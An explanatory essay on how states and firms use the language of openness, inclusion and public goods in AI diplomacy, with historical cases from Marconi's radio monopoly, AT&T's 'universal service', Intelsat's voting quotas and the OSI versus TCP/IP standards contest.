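# The language of openness in AI diplomacy: how states and firms use it, from telecommunications to open-weight models

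## What "open", "inclusive" and "public good" mean, and how such words can serve a strategy

Governments and companies often describe their artificial intelligence (AI) as open, inclusive or a public good. They usually offer something real that fits the description, such as a model that anyone may download, a training course or a seat in an international organisation. Using these words also helps them win customers, allies and more favourable rules. Radio and telephone companies fought over this vocabulary more than a century ago, and companies and states have used it for most new communications technologies since.

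Whether the BRICS countries, a group of eleven emerging economies, can depend on China's offer of open-source AI depends on what exactly is open, and for how long. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, put forward an "open source and inclusive AI initiative" and said that China would pioneer an open-source AI community for the members, according to the official *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech* (2026). On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls (rules that require permission for sending a technology abroad, or forbid it) on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and it promises simplified licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry gave the encouragement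 of open source as one of its two reasons for the measure, as 谢 and 黄 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Exporters would still need Beijing to issue the simplified licence.

### What can be open

Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, analysed some 224,000 academic abstracts on openness and identified 98 distinct concepts, including open surgery and trade openness. In AI, the word comes from software, where it began partly as branding. The free software movement of the 1980s held on principle that everyone should be free to run, study, change and share programs. Its politics deterred businesses, so in the late 1990s advocates adopted the name "open source" for much the same practices without the politics.

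An AI model does not fit the software pattern well, because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. A model has open weights if its developers publish them, even if they publish nothing else. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and adjust the model. Open-source AI is a stricter label. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit body that has kept the definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. It also requires "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data but not the data themselves, as Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, and critics have attacked that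 concession. Meta's Llama 2, which the company advertised as open source, fails even this definition. Critics use the word "openwashing" for calling a product open to gain the credit while withholding much of what the word implies.

In the disputes over AI and over earlier technologies, at least seven different things go by the name of open.

| What is open | What an outsider can do | What the owner may still hold |
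|---|---|---|
| A technical standard | Build compatible products | Essential patents, which nobody who implements the standard can avoid, and the fees on them |
| Source code | Read, run and alter the program | The trained weights, and the say over what enters the official version |
| Model weights | Run and adjust the model on private machines | The training data, the training code and the next model |
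| Training data | Check what the model learned from | The computing power that retraining would take |
| Access to a service | Send requests to a model on the owner's machines | Everything else, including the off switch |
| Membership of an organisation | Attend and speak | The agenda, the budget and the staff |
| A share in its decisions | Vote, amend or block | The technology under discussion |

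A speaker can offer the kind of openness in one row of this table and let the audience believe it is another. Access to a service is the easiest kind to mistake for something more. A model is closed if its owner keeps the weights private and offers access only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), however many people use it. Paris and colleagues point out that downloading a model gives users independence and privacy that an API cannot guarantee. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from some of its most powerful models, as Chan (2026) reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The restriction did not last, but no government could have enforced one at all on weights already downloaded abroad.

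A share in decisions can matter even when the code is already open. PyTorch, the software in which researchers build much of modern AI, had open code for years while Meta, which created it, decided what went into it. In 2022 Meta handed control to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit body, and the code remained as open as before. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, cites a study which found that Meta's own contributions then fell, those of chip makers rose, and total activity did not grow. A plausible explanation is that chip makers had held back while a single company could change the terms on them.

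"Inclusion" is similarly broad. In AI diplomacy it means that poorer countries should share in access to AI, training and decisions about its rules. Osborne, drawing on earlier researchers, lists four things companies may mean by "democratising" AI: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits, or a wider say in governance. They mostly mean use or development. The BRICS initiative also focuses mainly on these two. Xi offered the community, cooperation on language models, and seminars and courses, but did not settle who would run the community. Elsewhere in the speech, he said that all countries must write international rules.

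### Which parts are public goods

Economists call something a "public good" only if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily shut others out. Street lighting is a common example. A sandwich meets neither condition, and subscription television meets only the first.

Published weights come close to the definition of a public good. Copying them costs next to nothing, and a hospital in Nairobi can run a model without reducing what is available to a bank in São Paulo. Once thousands of copies exist, it is impractical to keep anyone from using the model, although a licence can still legally exclude some users.

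The machines that run the models are different, because a chip answering the hospital's question cannot answer the bank's at the same moment, a power station sells each unit of electricity once, and the owners of both can turn customers away. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes. Storing it takes fourteen data-centre chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, which leaves no memory for the work of answering users. Much smaller open models run on a laptop and suffice for many jobs, so free model files are useful even to people without a data centre, though the files of the most advanced models are the least useful to them. Building a model is harder still. Paris and colleagues argue that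 publishing code and knowledge does not spread the capability itself, because few can afford the resources that training takes.

Diplomats use the phrase much more loosely. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (July 2026), Xi said that China was "always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". His examples were a governance initiative, a UN resolution, an action plan and a new body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). But an organisation can refuse members. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. However good the courses are, an economist would call them aid, because a place taken by one official is not available to another. The useful questions about aid are how much there is, who gets it and who can stop it.

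### How open language can pay

Much of the commercial logic rests on complements, products that people buy together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. In his blog post *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Commoditising a product means making it so interchangeable that competition drives its price down towards its cost. According to Spolsky, IBM spent millions on open-source software because it was becoming a consulting company, and consulting sells better when the software is cheap. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell servers.

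In a hypothetical example, a firm would pay up to $100 a month for an AI assistant for its customers. It needs a model and hosting, meaning machines to run the model on. Hosting costs $30 to provide, and competition among hosts keeps the price near that. The seller of the only good model charges $60, so the firm pays $90 in total and comes out $10 ahead.

Then another company publishes an equivalent model for free. The seller can no longer charge $60. The hosts still undercut one another, so the firm pays $30 and comes out $70 ahead. A smaller business that values the assistant at $50 can now buy it too. The hosts earn no more on each customer, but they have more customers.

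The result changes if a single company controls the hosting, perhaps because it owns the only suitable data centre in the country. When the model cost money, that company and the model's seller had to split whatever the firm would pay above cost, $70 at most. Now that the model is free, the host has nobody to split it with. It can charge $95, which leaves the firm $5 ahead, and the smaller business still goes without. Nearly all the gain from the free model goes to the company that controls the scarce hosting.

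The essay *Laws of Tech* generalises this pattern from Spolsky: a company tries to dominate one layer of a product while encouraging so much competition in the neighbouring layers that no rival monopolist can appear there. When a company with a large cloud business praises free models, or a government whose firms build data centres abroad does so, the hosting market is the place to look for a motive. Another motive is simply to hurt a rival. The original seller loses its $60 whoever controls the hosting, and for a competitor that trails behind it, that may be enough. Osborne lists undercutting a rival's product among the known reasons why companies take part in open-source projects.

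Calling the free product in the example "equivalent" leaves out the time, retraining and conversion needed to switch to it, which Spolsky insisted belong in the price. A company can also get the strategy wrong. Sun Microsystems sold hardware, yet it promoted free software and Java, a system that let programs run on anybody's hardware. In the Joel on Software post, Spolsky asks, in effect, what Sun expected to have left to sell.

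Openness also draws other people to one's own technology. A standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and the company whose design is widely adopted already has products that fit. An open standard is a published specification that any firm may implement, but firms may have to pay for patents to do so, so wide adoption can bring the company that wrote it income as well as influence. With software, the return is often labour. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that the spread of PyTorch had "been very valuable for us", because outside researchers then produce work in a form that Meta can use. A leaked Google memo of 2023 advised the company to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us"; Osborne quotes both. States have similar motives. Smith and colleagues report that France financed the core developers of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library,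 both to build a commons for data science and to serve its own competitiveness and digital sovereignty.

The last use of open language is to win political support. A company that calls its models open can recruit students, start-ups and professors, who have their own reasons to join because they use the models, into a campaign against a safety rule that would cost it money. If a law is gentler on open systems, the definition of "open" is worth money, and Smith and colleagues accordingly treat the authority to define the word as a form of power. A government that calls its offer inclusive can hope for votes in bodies where every state has one. In Shanghai, Xi encouraged open source, promised the training places and asked his audience to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that Chinese officials commonly direct at American controls on chips. Three months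 later, China's commerce ministry cited national security for its own controls. Similarly, the White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 made openness a strategic priority, while the United States continued to bar China from the best chips.

### Promises and commitments

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin argued in their 1996 article *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still be informative. Their example is a worker who tells an employer whether she is suited to a demanding job. If the wrong job would make her miserable, she has good reason to be truthful and the employer can believe her. If she would want the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her answer. They also described promises that the speaker does best to keep once others believe them. If a company that makes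 its money from hosting promises to keep publishing models, it will probably do so for as long as hosting is profitable.

Some acts can be relied on even after the speaker's interest has gone, because they are hard to undo. One is publishing weights under a permissive licence. The grant in the Apache 2.0 licence, a common choice, is worded as perpetual and irrevocable, and a developer who regretted it could not call the copies back anyway. The exemption in China's October draft covers exactly this category, which no official could recall. A developer that has only promised to release next year's model can delay it, publish a weaker one or sell access instead without breaching a contract. Partial commitments fall between the two, such as transferring a project to an independent foundation or publicly pledging not to enforce patents.

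Openly released weights can't be taken back, but they become outdated, often within a year or so, as better models appear. A country that has built its public services on a free model therefore has a firm right to a model that is losing value, and depends on a non-binding promise for access to newer ones.

Audiences can sometimes hold speakers to their words. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig's 2001 article *The Community Trap* asks why the European Union agreed to admit formerly communist countries to its east when several member governments expected to lose by it. It argues that the applicants and their supporters kept citing the members' own declarations about a Europe of liberal democracies. Governments that disliked enlargement could not openly oppose it without looking like hypocrites, so they gave way. In a rhetorical trap like this, words that a speaker chose because they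 were useful become hard to abandon. The trap works only on a speaker who cares what its audience thinks, and only if the audience remembers the words and can act on them. A company whose customers have nowhere else to go can abandon its words more easily, and so can a government whose critics owe it money.

### Judging a claim

Four questions follow from all this, and they apply equally to American, Chinese, European and corporate speakers.

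1. What does the speaker give, and what does it keep?
2. Who gains if others accept the claim?
3. What binds the speaker later?
4. What did the speaker do when its interests changed?

IBM's personal computer is an old example of openness serving a strategy. IBM used off-the-shelf parts and documented the connections between them in a published manual, as the Joel on Software post recounts, but it kept its copyright in the basic start-up code. Buyers gained cheap memory cards and disk drives, and IBM hoped to sell more computers. IBM could change the design of later machines, but it could not unpublish the manual, and rivals such as Compaq used it to build legal copies. Microsoft, which had kept the right to sell the operating system to everyone, profited from each copy. In 1987 IBM brought out a new line of machines with a new internal connection, for which it wanted licence fees. Its rivals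 kept the old design and extended it among themselves, and most of the market stayed with them.

The fourth question usually yields the best evidence, but only late, because a speaker's good conduct does not distinguish principle from convenience until its interests have changed. Self-interest alone is not a reason to dismiss a claim. Osborne quotes Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, as saying when the company released Llama 2 that "Openness isn't altruism" and that Meta thought openness was in its own interest. A developer who could not otherwise afford a model is no worse off because of that motive. Good intentions also do not put chips in a country that has none, or stop a criminal from misusing published weights.

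Motives are also hard to identify. Spolsky based his argument on Netscape's strategy, then conceded that its managers had probably just gone along with their programmers, who had found a profitable scheme by accident. Osborne studied 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation and found that individual company developers had often championed them, for reasons that need not match their employers'. Ministries and presidencies are also made up of people with differing motives.

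Licences, prices and hardware determine whether an offer helps people now, and one can check them without knowing the motive behind the offer. Motive matters for predicting whether the offer will still be there in five years, which depends on what the speaker wants from it and on whether anything would hold the speaker to it once they no longer want that.

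## Radio, telephones and satellites: early campaigns for open and universal service, 1903 to 1973

Radio was only a few years old when governments began to argue about who had to answer whose messages. Americans then fought over telephones, and in the 1960s the members of a new satellite organisation fought over votes. Because all three disputes ended long ago, we can ask all four questions about the claims of openness made in each, including the last, what the speaker did when its interests changed.

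### Marconi and the Berlin conferences

Wireless telegraphy sent Morse code by radio and was most useful at sea, because cables could not reach ships. The Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi took it to Britain and formed a company there in 1897. Within a few years the company had the leading network of coast stations, which would not exchange ordinary messages with ships that carried another maker's equipment. When the German emperor's brother sailed home from a visit to the United States on a ship with German equipment, Marconi stations on both sides of the Atlantic refused to communicate with it, according to Balbi's *How Marconi Shaped the Italian Wireless Policy*.

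Suppose a shipowner wants a radio for a route that passes ten coast stations, eight of them Marconi's. A rival set may be cheaper and work just as well, but it reaches only two stations, so the owner buys Marconi's. The next owner then finds more Marconi ships at sea as well as more Marconi stations on land. A competitor therefore had to build a chain of stations before it could sell its first set on equal terms. Marconi also strengthened its position with contracts. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, ran signal stations for shipping news, and it agreed to use only Marconi's system in them and to ignore ships that used any other.

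Germany had political and commercial reasons to object. Tworek (2016) writes in *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* that German officials believed Britain controlled the world's undersea cables and would use them to spy on Germany and damage its reputation. They were partly mistaken, since most cables belonged to private multinational companies, but Britain had refused landing rights to a German-American cable in the late 1890s after ten years of negotiation. Radio offered a way to avoid the cables. In 1903 two electrical companies, Siemens & Halske and AEG, founded Telefunken with the emperor's encouragement, and government contracts supplied 70 to 80 per cent of its early revenue. Telefunken would struggle to sell radio sets to merchant ships if the best coast stations would not answer them.

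German officials mentioned none of this when they opened a nine-country conference in Berlin in August 1903. The postal secretary, Kraetke, asked the delegates to put "general above local interests" and to protect every installation, whatever its system, according to the minutes in the International Telecommunication Union's *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903). (The union is now the UN's telecommunications agency.) Kraetke's deputy, Sydow, attacked the Lloyd's contract and said that such a young technology would improve only through free competition among the engineers of all nations.

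Opponents of the German proposal also appealed to free competition. J. C. Lamb of the British Post Office pointed out that anyone had been free to build a service in Britain, that companies had done so at great expense, and that the proposal would make them serve competitors that had not. He suggested that the companies might at least charge more for those competitors' messages. His objection was reasonable, because fewer companies will invest in building stations if latecomers can use them on the same terms.

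Lieutenant Luigi Solari of the Italian navy went further and proposed that all countries temporarily adopt the single best system. He said he had no fixed preference, then praised Marconi's transmissions across the Atlantic, which no other system had matched. Balbi found that the Marconi company paid Solari from 1903 and formally hired him in 1905.

Italy was also bound by an agreement with Marconi. In 1901 he offered the Italian armed forces free use of his patents. A 1904 contract confirmed the offer and let Italy copy his instruments, but for 14 years from February 1903 Italy's commercial stations could communicate only with stations that used Marconi equipment. Marconi refused when Italian ministers asked him to relax this clause. In 1905 he offered to cancel the whole agreement, but Balbi concludes that he knew Italy could not accept, because it would have lost free use of the patents.

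Seven of the nine delegations at the first Berlin radio conference in 1903, all but Britain and Italy, agreed to recommend that coast stations serve all ships (*Final Protocol, First International Radio Telegraphic Conference, Berlin, 1903*, reprinted in Howeth 1963). The second Berlin conference, in October and November 1906, turned the recommendation into a treaty, which 27 countries signed. Article 3 required coast stations and ships to exchange messages whatever system each used. Other clauses gave distress calls absolute priority and banned devices whose sole purpose was to block communication with other systems. Systems that by their nature could not communicate with others remained legal, so that the rule would not hinder invention.

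The Americans had the best evidence against the technical objection that different makes of equipment could not work together reliably. Their navy had run eight systems on its ships and coast stations for three years and was satisfied with the results, as the ambassador in Berlin reported to Washington (Tower (1906), in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*). The navy had also rejected the company's terms as monopolistic, according to Howeth (1963), in *The Unhurried Search for Radio Equipment*. In 1903 the Americans had advised against requiring ships to answer one another, because nobody could enforce the rule on the high seas. By 1906 they were demanding such a rule, at first alone. A British delegate promised to fight them "tooth and nail". The conference adopted the rule in a supplementary agreement, so that Britain and Italy could sign the main treaty without it. Twenty-one countries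 signed the supplement.

Britain also got an exception to Article 3 that let a government exempt particular coast stations if it opened others nearby to serve the public. Tower attributed the British difficulty to contracts with Marconi, but these cannot be the whole explanation. The war secretary, R. B. Haldane, told the House of Commons in July 1907 that the company had promised the Post Office in August 1904 to accept exchange between systems if Britain joined a convention (Hansard, 1907). The Admiralty also wanted to keep the stations it relied on in war free of other ships' traffic. Britain was not alone in this, since Article 21 exempted the naval and military stations of every signatory, including Germany, from the duty to exchange messages.

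In the same debate Sir Edward Sassoon, who opposed ratification, predicted that having to accept exchange would ruin the company's organisation. Stephen Gwynn thought the treaty's one purpose was to break up the Marconi company, whose monopoly he believed rested on efficiency. He was probably right about part of the German motive, but that did not make the rule a bad one. He had a better technical argument, which was that the regulations confined ships to two wavelengths, 300 and 600 metres, so several ships calling at once would drown one another out, whereas free choice of wavelength would have kept their signals apart. Haldane answered that a ship in trouble should be able to reach any nearby station, and the House let ratification proceed. According to the postmaster-general, Britain had to ratify before the end of March 1908 to keep the right to exempt stations (Hansard, 1908).

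Passengers and crews gained most, along with shipowners who could now choose a set on its merits. Marconi relaxed the Italian clause in 1911. The next convention, signed in London in 1912 a few months after the *Titanic* sank, moved the duty of ships to answer one another into Article 3 itself (UK Foreign Office, 1913). The Marconi company survived, and claimed in an August 1912 advertisement in its house magazine, The Marconigraph (1912), that more than 1,300 merchant ships carried its equipment.

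Germany had campaigned successfully against a wireless monopoly, but its own merchant fleet then came under one. In January 1911 the German wireless companies merged their shipping business into a new company with Marconi himself among the directors. The merger put about 150 ship stations under "single control", according to *Wireless Rivalry Ends* (1911) in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion. In return, Marconi's company gave up German shipping, according to the radio-history site Radiomuseum. In 1912 the former rivals agreed to share their patents worldwide on equal terms, according to the *Monograph of the electrical industry*. By then the monopoly mattered little to foreign ships, because the treaty gave them a right to an answer that no longer depended on German support.

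During the First World War Germany dropped the language of general interest. British ships had cut its cables, and from 1916 the government financed a plan to build its own network through stations in neutral countries. Tworek describes how Telefunken used a Danish businessman, Sophus Larsen, to win a contract in China while hiding that the German government was paying. Larsen's company was to run the stations for thirty years, and the government promised him a bonus of 10,000 marks if he used them to spread German news. Chinese officials suspected German backing and demanded proof that he was independent. Larsen transferred the contract to a Japanese firm to keep it from Marconi.

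### AT&T and "universal service"

American telephone companies had the same problem on land, and the company that refused to connect prevailed. After the Bell company's basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies opened exchanges. By 1907 they had almost half of the country's six million telephones. The Bell exchanges, which belonged to a group headed by AT&T, would not pass calls to a competing exchange in the same town, so a shop that wanted to hear from all its customers had to rent two telephones. Generally only businesses could afford this, according to MuniNetworks, a site about community-owned networks.

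Theodore Vail became president of AT&T in 1907, and the company soon adopted the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". The industry had long used grand language about connection. Decades earlier, according to *One System, Universal Service?* (2018), Samuel Morse wrote to the House of Representatives to propose that the government buy his patents, saying the telegraph would make "one neighborhood of the whole country".

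Milton Mueller, a historian of telecommunications, showed in his dissertation, *The Telephone War*, that Vail's phrase first meant an end to rival, unconnected systems, "rather than a telephone in every home". Most people now take it as a promise of a telephone for every household. Vail compared the network he wanted to the public roads, which run from every door to every other door. He wanted anyone with a telephone to be able to call anyone else who had one. That left out households without a telephone, which in 1920 were about two in three in the United States.

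On this reading, the slogan combined the goal of letting every subscriber reach every other with one way of achieving it, which was for a single company to absorb or control the rest. Governments could also pursue that goal as the Berlin conference had, by leaving the companies separate and making them exchange traffic. With "One System" printed beside "Universal Service", a reader could easily suppose that universal service required a single system.

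The slogan also gave regulators something to protect. To justify a monopoly to the public, Vail said that AT&T would accept public control of its rates and service, provided that the regulators were fair and competent. This was a considerable concession from an American industrialist of the time, but it cost AT&T less than competition would have. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust suit, the company promised the government that it would stop buying competing companies without approval and would let independents use its long-distance lines. It did not promise to connect local calls between competing exchanges in the same town. In 1921 Congress allowed competing telephone companies to merge with a regulator's consent, and one town after another ended up with a single company.

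Mueller (1994), in *Universal Service in Telephone History*, disputes the usual defence of the arrangement, which is that monopoly and subsidised rates eventually put a telephone in nearly every home. His book *Universal Service* (Mueller, 2013) gives much of the credit to the years of competition before the monopoly. Because Bell refused to connect with its rivals, neither side's customers could call the other's. Each company therefore had to sign up as many people and places as it could, including small towns and farms that Bell had neglected. Mueller also found that Bell won because it could connect its customers to almost everyone within about a hundred miles, where most people's calls went, and not because of the very long-distance service it liked to advertise.

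The later figures are weaker evidence for the monopoly than its defenders suggest. The share of American households with a telephone rose only from about 35 per cent in 1920 to 37 per cent in 1940, though the Depression explains much of the slow growth. The share reached about 90 per cent by 1970, but Americans had also become much richer over those three decades.

AT&T changed how it used the phrase "universal service" when its interests changed. When newcomers began to compete for its long-distance business in the 1970s, the company argued that this would endanger universal service, because profits from long-distance calls kept local telephones cheap. By then the phrase meant an affordable telephone in every home, and many people read that meaning back into Vail's slogan. The government broke up the company in 1984.

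Subscribers did benefit from Vail's version. They got one telephone, one directory and a connection to every other subscriber, which Mueller accepts was what users valued in a single system. But they lost the competitor that had made Bell lower its prices and extend its lines. It is harder to say whether they could have been connected without losing that competitor. The Berlin rule worked for radio, but two radio sets need only share a wavelength, while two telephone exchanges must run lines to each other and split the revenue from each call. Hostile companies would have found this difficult but not impossible, since American companies did later connect with one another under regulation.

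### Intelsat

In December 1961 the UN General Assembly declared, in Resolution 1721, that satellite communications should be available to the nations of the world "on a global and non-discriminatory basis". The United States had pressed for the resolution. It led the Soviet Union in this part of the space race, and a worldwide service run from Washington would show poorer countries what American technology could do for them. In 1962 Congress provided for a private company to build such a service. The Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, opened in February 1963 (COMSAT 1978). Telephone and telegraph companies held half of its shares, and AT&T was the largest shareholder.

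Comsat needed partners because other countries' telephone administrations owned the far end of every international call. In August 1964 governments signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. In the preamble, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), they recalled the UN resolution and announced a single global system for the benefit of all nations. Any ITU member state could join, but this excluded the People's Republic of China because the government in Taiwan held China's seat.

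An annex divided the ownership into quotas. Comsat had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Canada 3.75. Fourteen others shared the remaining 14.65 per cent, and the Vatican had the smallest quota, 0.05. None of the nineteen was in Africa or Latin America. Each signatory paid its quota of an estimated $200 million in costs and had votes on the governing committee equal to its quota. A signatory with less than 1.5 per cent had to combine its quota with others to get a seat.

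The committee took ordinary decisions by a majority of votes cast, so Comsat, with 61 votes, could carry them alone if a quorum was present. Important decisions, such as the type of satellite, the budget, the charges and the larger contracts, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, which meant 73.5. If the committee failed to agree within sixty days on certain matters that would delay the first satellites, the required margin fell to 8.5 and the total to 69.5.

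| Votes in favour, at the original quotas | Total | Important decision (73.5) | After sixty days (69.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comsat alone | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| Comsat and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| Comsat, France and West Germany | 73.2 | Fails | Passes |
| Comsat, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Every member except Comsat | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

The formula gave the other members some protection, because Comsat needed the support of at least two sizeable partners on most important questions. Even under the lower margin, Britain's support alone would have left Comsat a tenth of a vote short. But nothing could pass without Comsat, and new members could not end its majority. Their original quotas together could not exceed 17 per cent, and everyone else's shrank in proportion to make room. If new members had taken the full 17 per cent, Comsat would still have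 held 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 per cent. Comsat was also Intelsat's manager, so it prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, invited bids and chose most of the contractors. This was a greater concentration of roles than China has in WAICO, the AI organisation that China founded in 2026 and leads.

European members complained that Comsat was majority owner, manager and guardian of American interests all at once, and that American manufacturers got most of the work. The treaty required the committee to spread contracts in proportion to quotas only where bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, and few European companies could yet match firms that had already built satellites. Smaller countries wanted an assembly in which each state had a vote. The members met in Washington in February and March 1969 to negotiate permanent terms, as the 1964 agreement required, and disputed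 even Comsat's power to sign contracts for everybody. One paper defended this power on the ground that it had worked well for business ranging from tracking stations in Italy and Australia to contracts for satellite capacity (*Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969)).

The permanent agreements opened for signature in August 1971 and came into force on 12 February 1973. They gave Intelsat its own legal personality. Members had one vote each in both an assembly of governments and a meeting of the telephone administrations and companies, but a board of governors still made most decisions about money and equipment, and votes there still depended on investment. Investment now depended on use of the satellites, so Comsat's share would fall as other countries' traffic grew, and no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however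 large the investment they represented. An important decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their votes. The second rule allowed the other governors to overrule Comsat for the first time, if nearly all of them agreed. Comsat remained manager under contract for up to six years while an international staff prepared to take over.

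Comsat gave up this much partly because the interim treaty was meant to be replaced. Article IX required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, followed by a conference, and gave every party a chance to help determine general policy. It also protected existing investments, so the Americans had less to fear from a new vote. Comsat also wanted as many countries as possible to build ground stations and send traffic. Membership had grown from eleven countries in 1964 to about eighty.

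Many members gained a lot from Intelsat. A country with one approved ground station could call the others directly instead of through cables to London or Paris, and it paid the same rate per unit of capacity as the richest member. The satellites covered all inhabited regions by the summer of 1969, in time to carry the Moon landing to several continents. Members could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system. Each country had to pay for its own ground station, so access on equal terms was worth little to a government that could not afford one.

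The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 founded a rival, Intersputnik, which gave every member one vote. Despite their equal votes, the other members depended on the Soviet Union for the first satellites and the rockets that launched them.

The United States also used the phrase "single global system" to justify a 1965 policy of refusing to help other countries launch commercial communications satellites outside Intelsat. When France and West Germany needed an American rocket for Symphonie, a satellite they were building together, Washington agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. In 1973 European governments approved a rocket of their own, which became Ariane.

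## Computer-network and mobile-phone standards, 1977 to 2009: who called their system open and who won

The argument over connection spread to computers in the 1970s, when companies and governments began to link them over telephone lines. People debating AI today often draw a lesson from what followed. According to Digital Watch's *The strategic shift toward open-source AI*, Jovan Kurbalija, director of the diplomacy-training foundation Diplo, argues that open systems tend to prevail. His examples include the victory of TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet runs, over its rival OSI, and he expects open AI models to prevail over closed ones too. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August, similarly cites the success of open-source software as a reason to support open-weight models.

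OSI stands for Open Systems Interconnection, and its supporters spent more than a decade presenting it as the open alternative to IBM. Its defeat therefore cannot show that an open system beat a closed one.

### OSI and TCP/IP

The historian Andrew Russell describes the contest in his book *Open Standards and the Digital Age* and his 2013 IEEE Spectrum article *OSI*. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry, with French and American support, asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, to write the standards that computers needed for "open working". Most customers then built their networks to a single manufacturer's design. IBM had introduced its own design in 1974, and Europe's state telephone monopolies were planning others. Common standards would let smaller manufacturers compete with IBM and the monopolies,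 and Russell thinks the British chose the word "open" for that reason as much as for technical ones.

Charles Bachman, an American database expert who chaired the ISO committee, divided communication between computers into seven layers. Suppose a car factory e-mails an order to a supplier that uses a different make of computer. The seventh and highest layer contains the rules of e-mail itself, such as where the address goes. The sixth sets how to represent the text, and the fifth keeps the exchange between the two machines in order. The fourth makes sure that every piece of the message arrives, the third finds a route across the networks in between, the second carries each piece over one link, and the first handles the signals in the cable. Each layer relies only on the services of the one beneath it, so the factory could replace copper cable with radio without changing its e-mail program,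 and separate committees could work on separate layers at the same time. General Motors, which had dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers with largely incompatible equipment, became a leading supporter of the model.

Any interested party could join the OSI committees, and IBM did. Each proposal had to pass through four stages, from working draft to international standard, and the delegates had employers and products to protect. John Day, a member of the American delegation, recalled that IBM's representatives expertly intervened in the other delegates' quarrels and "played them like a violin". The delegates also disagreed on technical grounds. The computer engineers wanted a network to send each packet of data separately, like a letter. The telephone engineers wanted it to set up a path first, like a telephone call, which suited their existing business. The delegates included both designs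 in the standard, which made OSI bigger and harder to build. ISO published the seven-layer model in 1984, and the detailed standards that manufacturers needed followed one at a time.

Governments used their purchasing to support OSI. In September 1986 representatives of 19 American government organisations began to draw up a list of OSI protocols for agencies to buy, according to the website History of Computer Communications. The government adopted the list as a federal standard in February 1989 and enforced it from 15 August 1990. *GOSIP Overview*, a guide to the rule, calls it "compulsory and binding" for all new networking products and services. NIST, the US standards agency, hoped the rule would widen the choice of suppliers and encourage companies to make OSI products. This was a reasonable use of a large customer's influence, and it favoured an international standard over TCP/IP, which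 the government's own Defense Department had paid for.

TCP/IP grew out of a failed attempt to set an international standard. In 1975 an international group of network researchers submitted a design to the standards body of the world's telephone administrations, which rejected it as risky and untested. The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and went to work with Robert Kahn at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. There they could develop their protocols with a small community of contractors, without needing competitors' consent. ARPA and another defence agency subsidised researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 ARPA forced everyone on its network to adopt them.

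By the time OSI products reached the market, customers could install TCP/IP for free. OSI was more complete, but it was expensive, and equipment makers had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. In *OSI*, a mailing-list comment on Russell's article, the internet engineer Chiappa (2013) found the history accurate but thought it focused too much on committees. TCP/IP already had users, which gave it the same advantage that Marconi's larger network had at sea.

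The American purchasing rule could not make up for this. NIST acknowledged that fewer commercial products existed for OSI than for the internet protocols, even though agencies had committed themselves to OSI. It dropped the OSI requirement in May 1995, in *Profiles for Open Systems Internetworking Technologies (POSIT)*. The agency still advised buyers to avoid products that would tie them to a single vendor, which had been its original aim.

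OSI was more open than the internet in one respect. Its designers had to satisfy everyone who turned up, while the internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) replies to a message in which Andrew Sullivan summarises Russell's book this way. The internet engineers' meetings later became large and informal, and the engineers were proud of having little procedure. In 1992 one of them, David Clark, said that they rejected "kings, presidents, and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Russell's earlier article, *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006), treats the second phrase as a summary of the engineers' politics as well as their methods.

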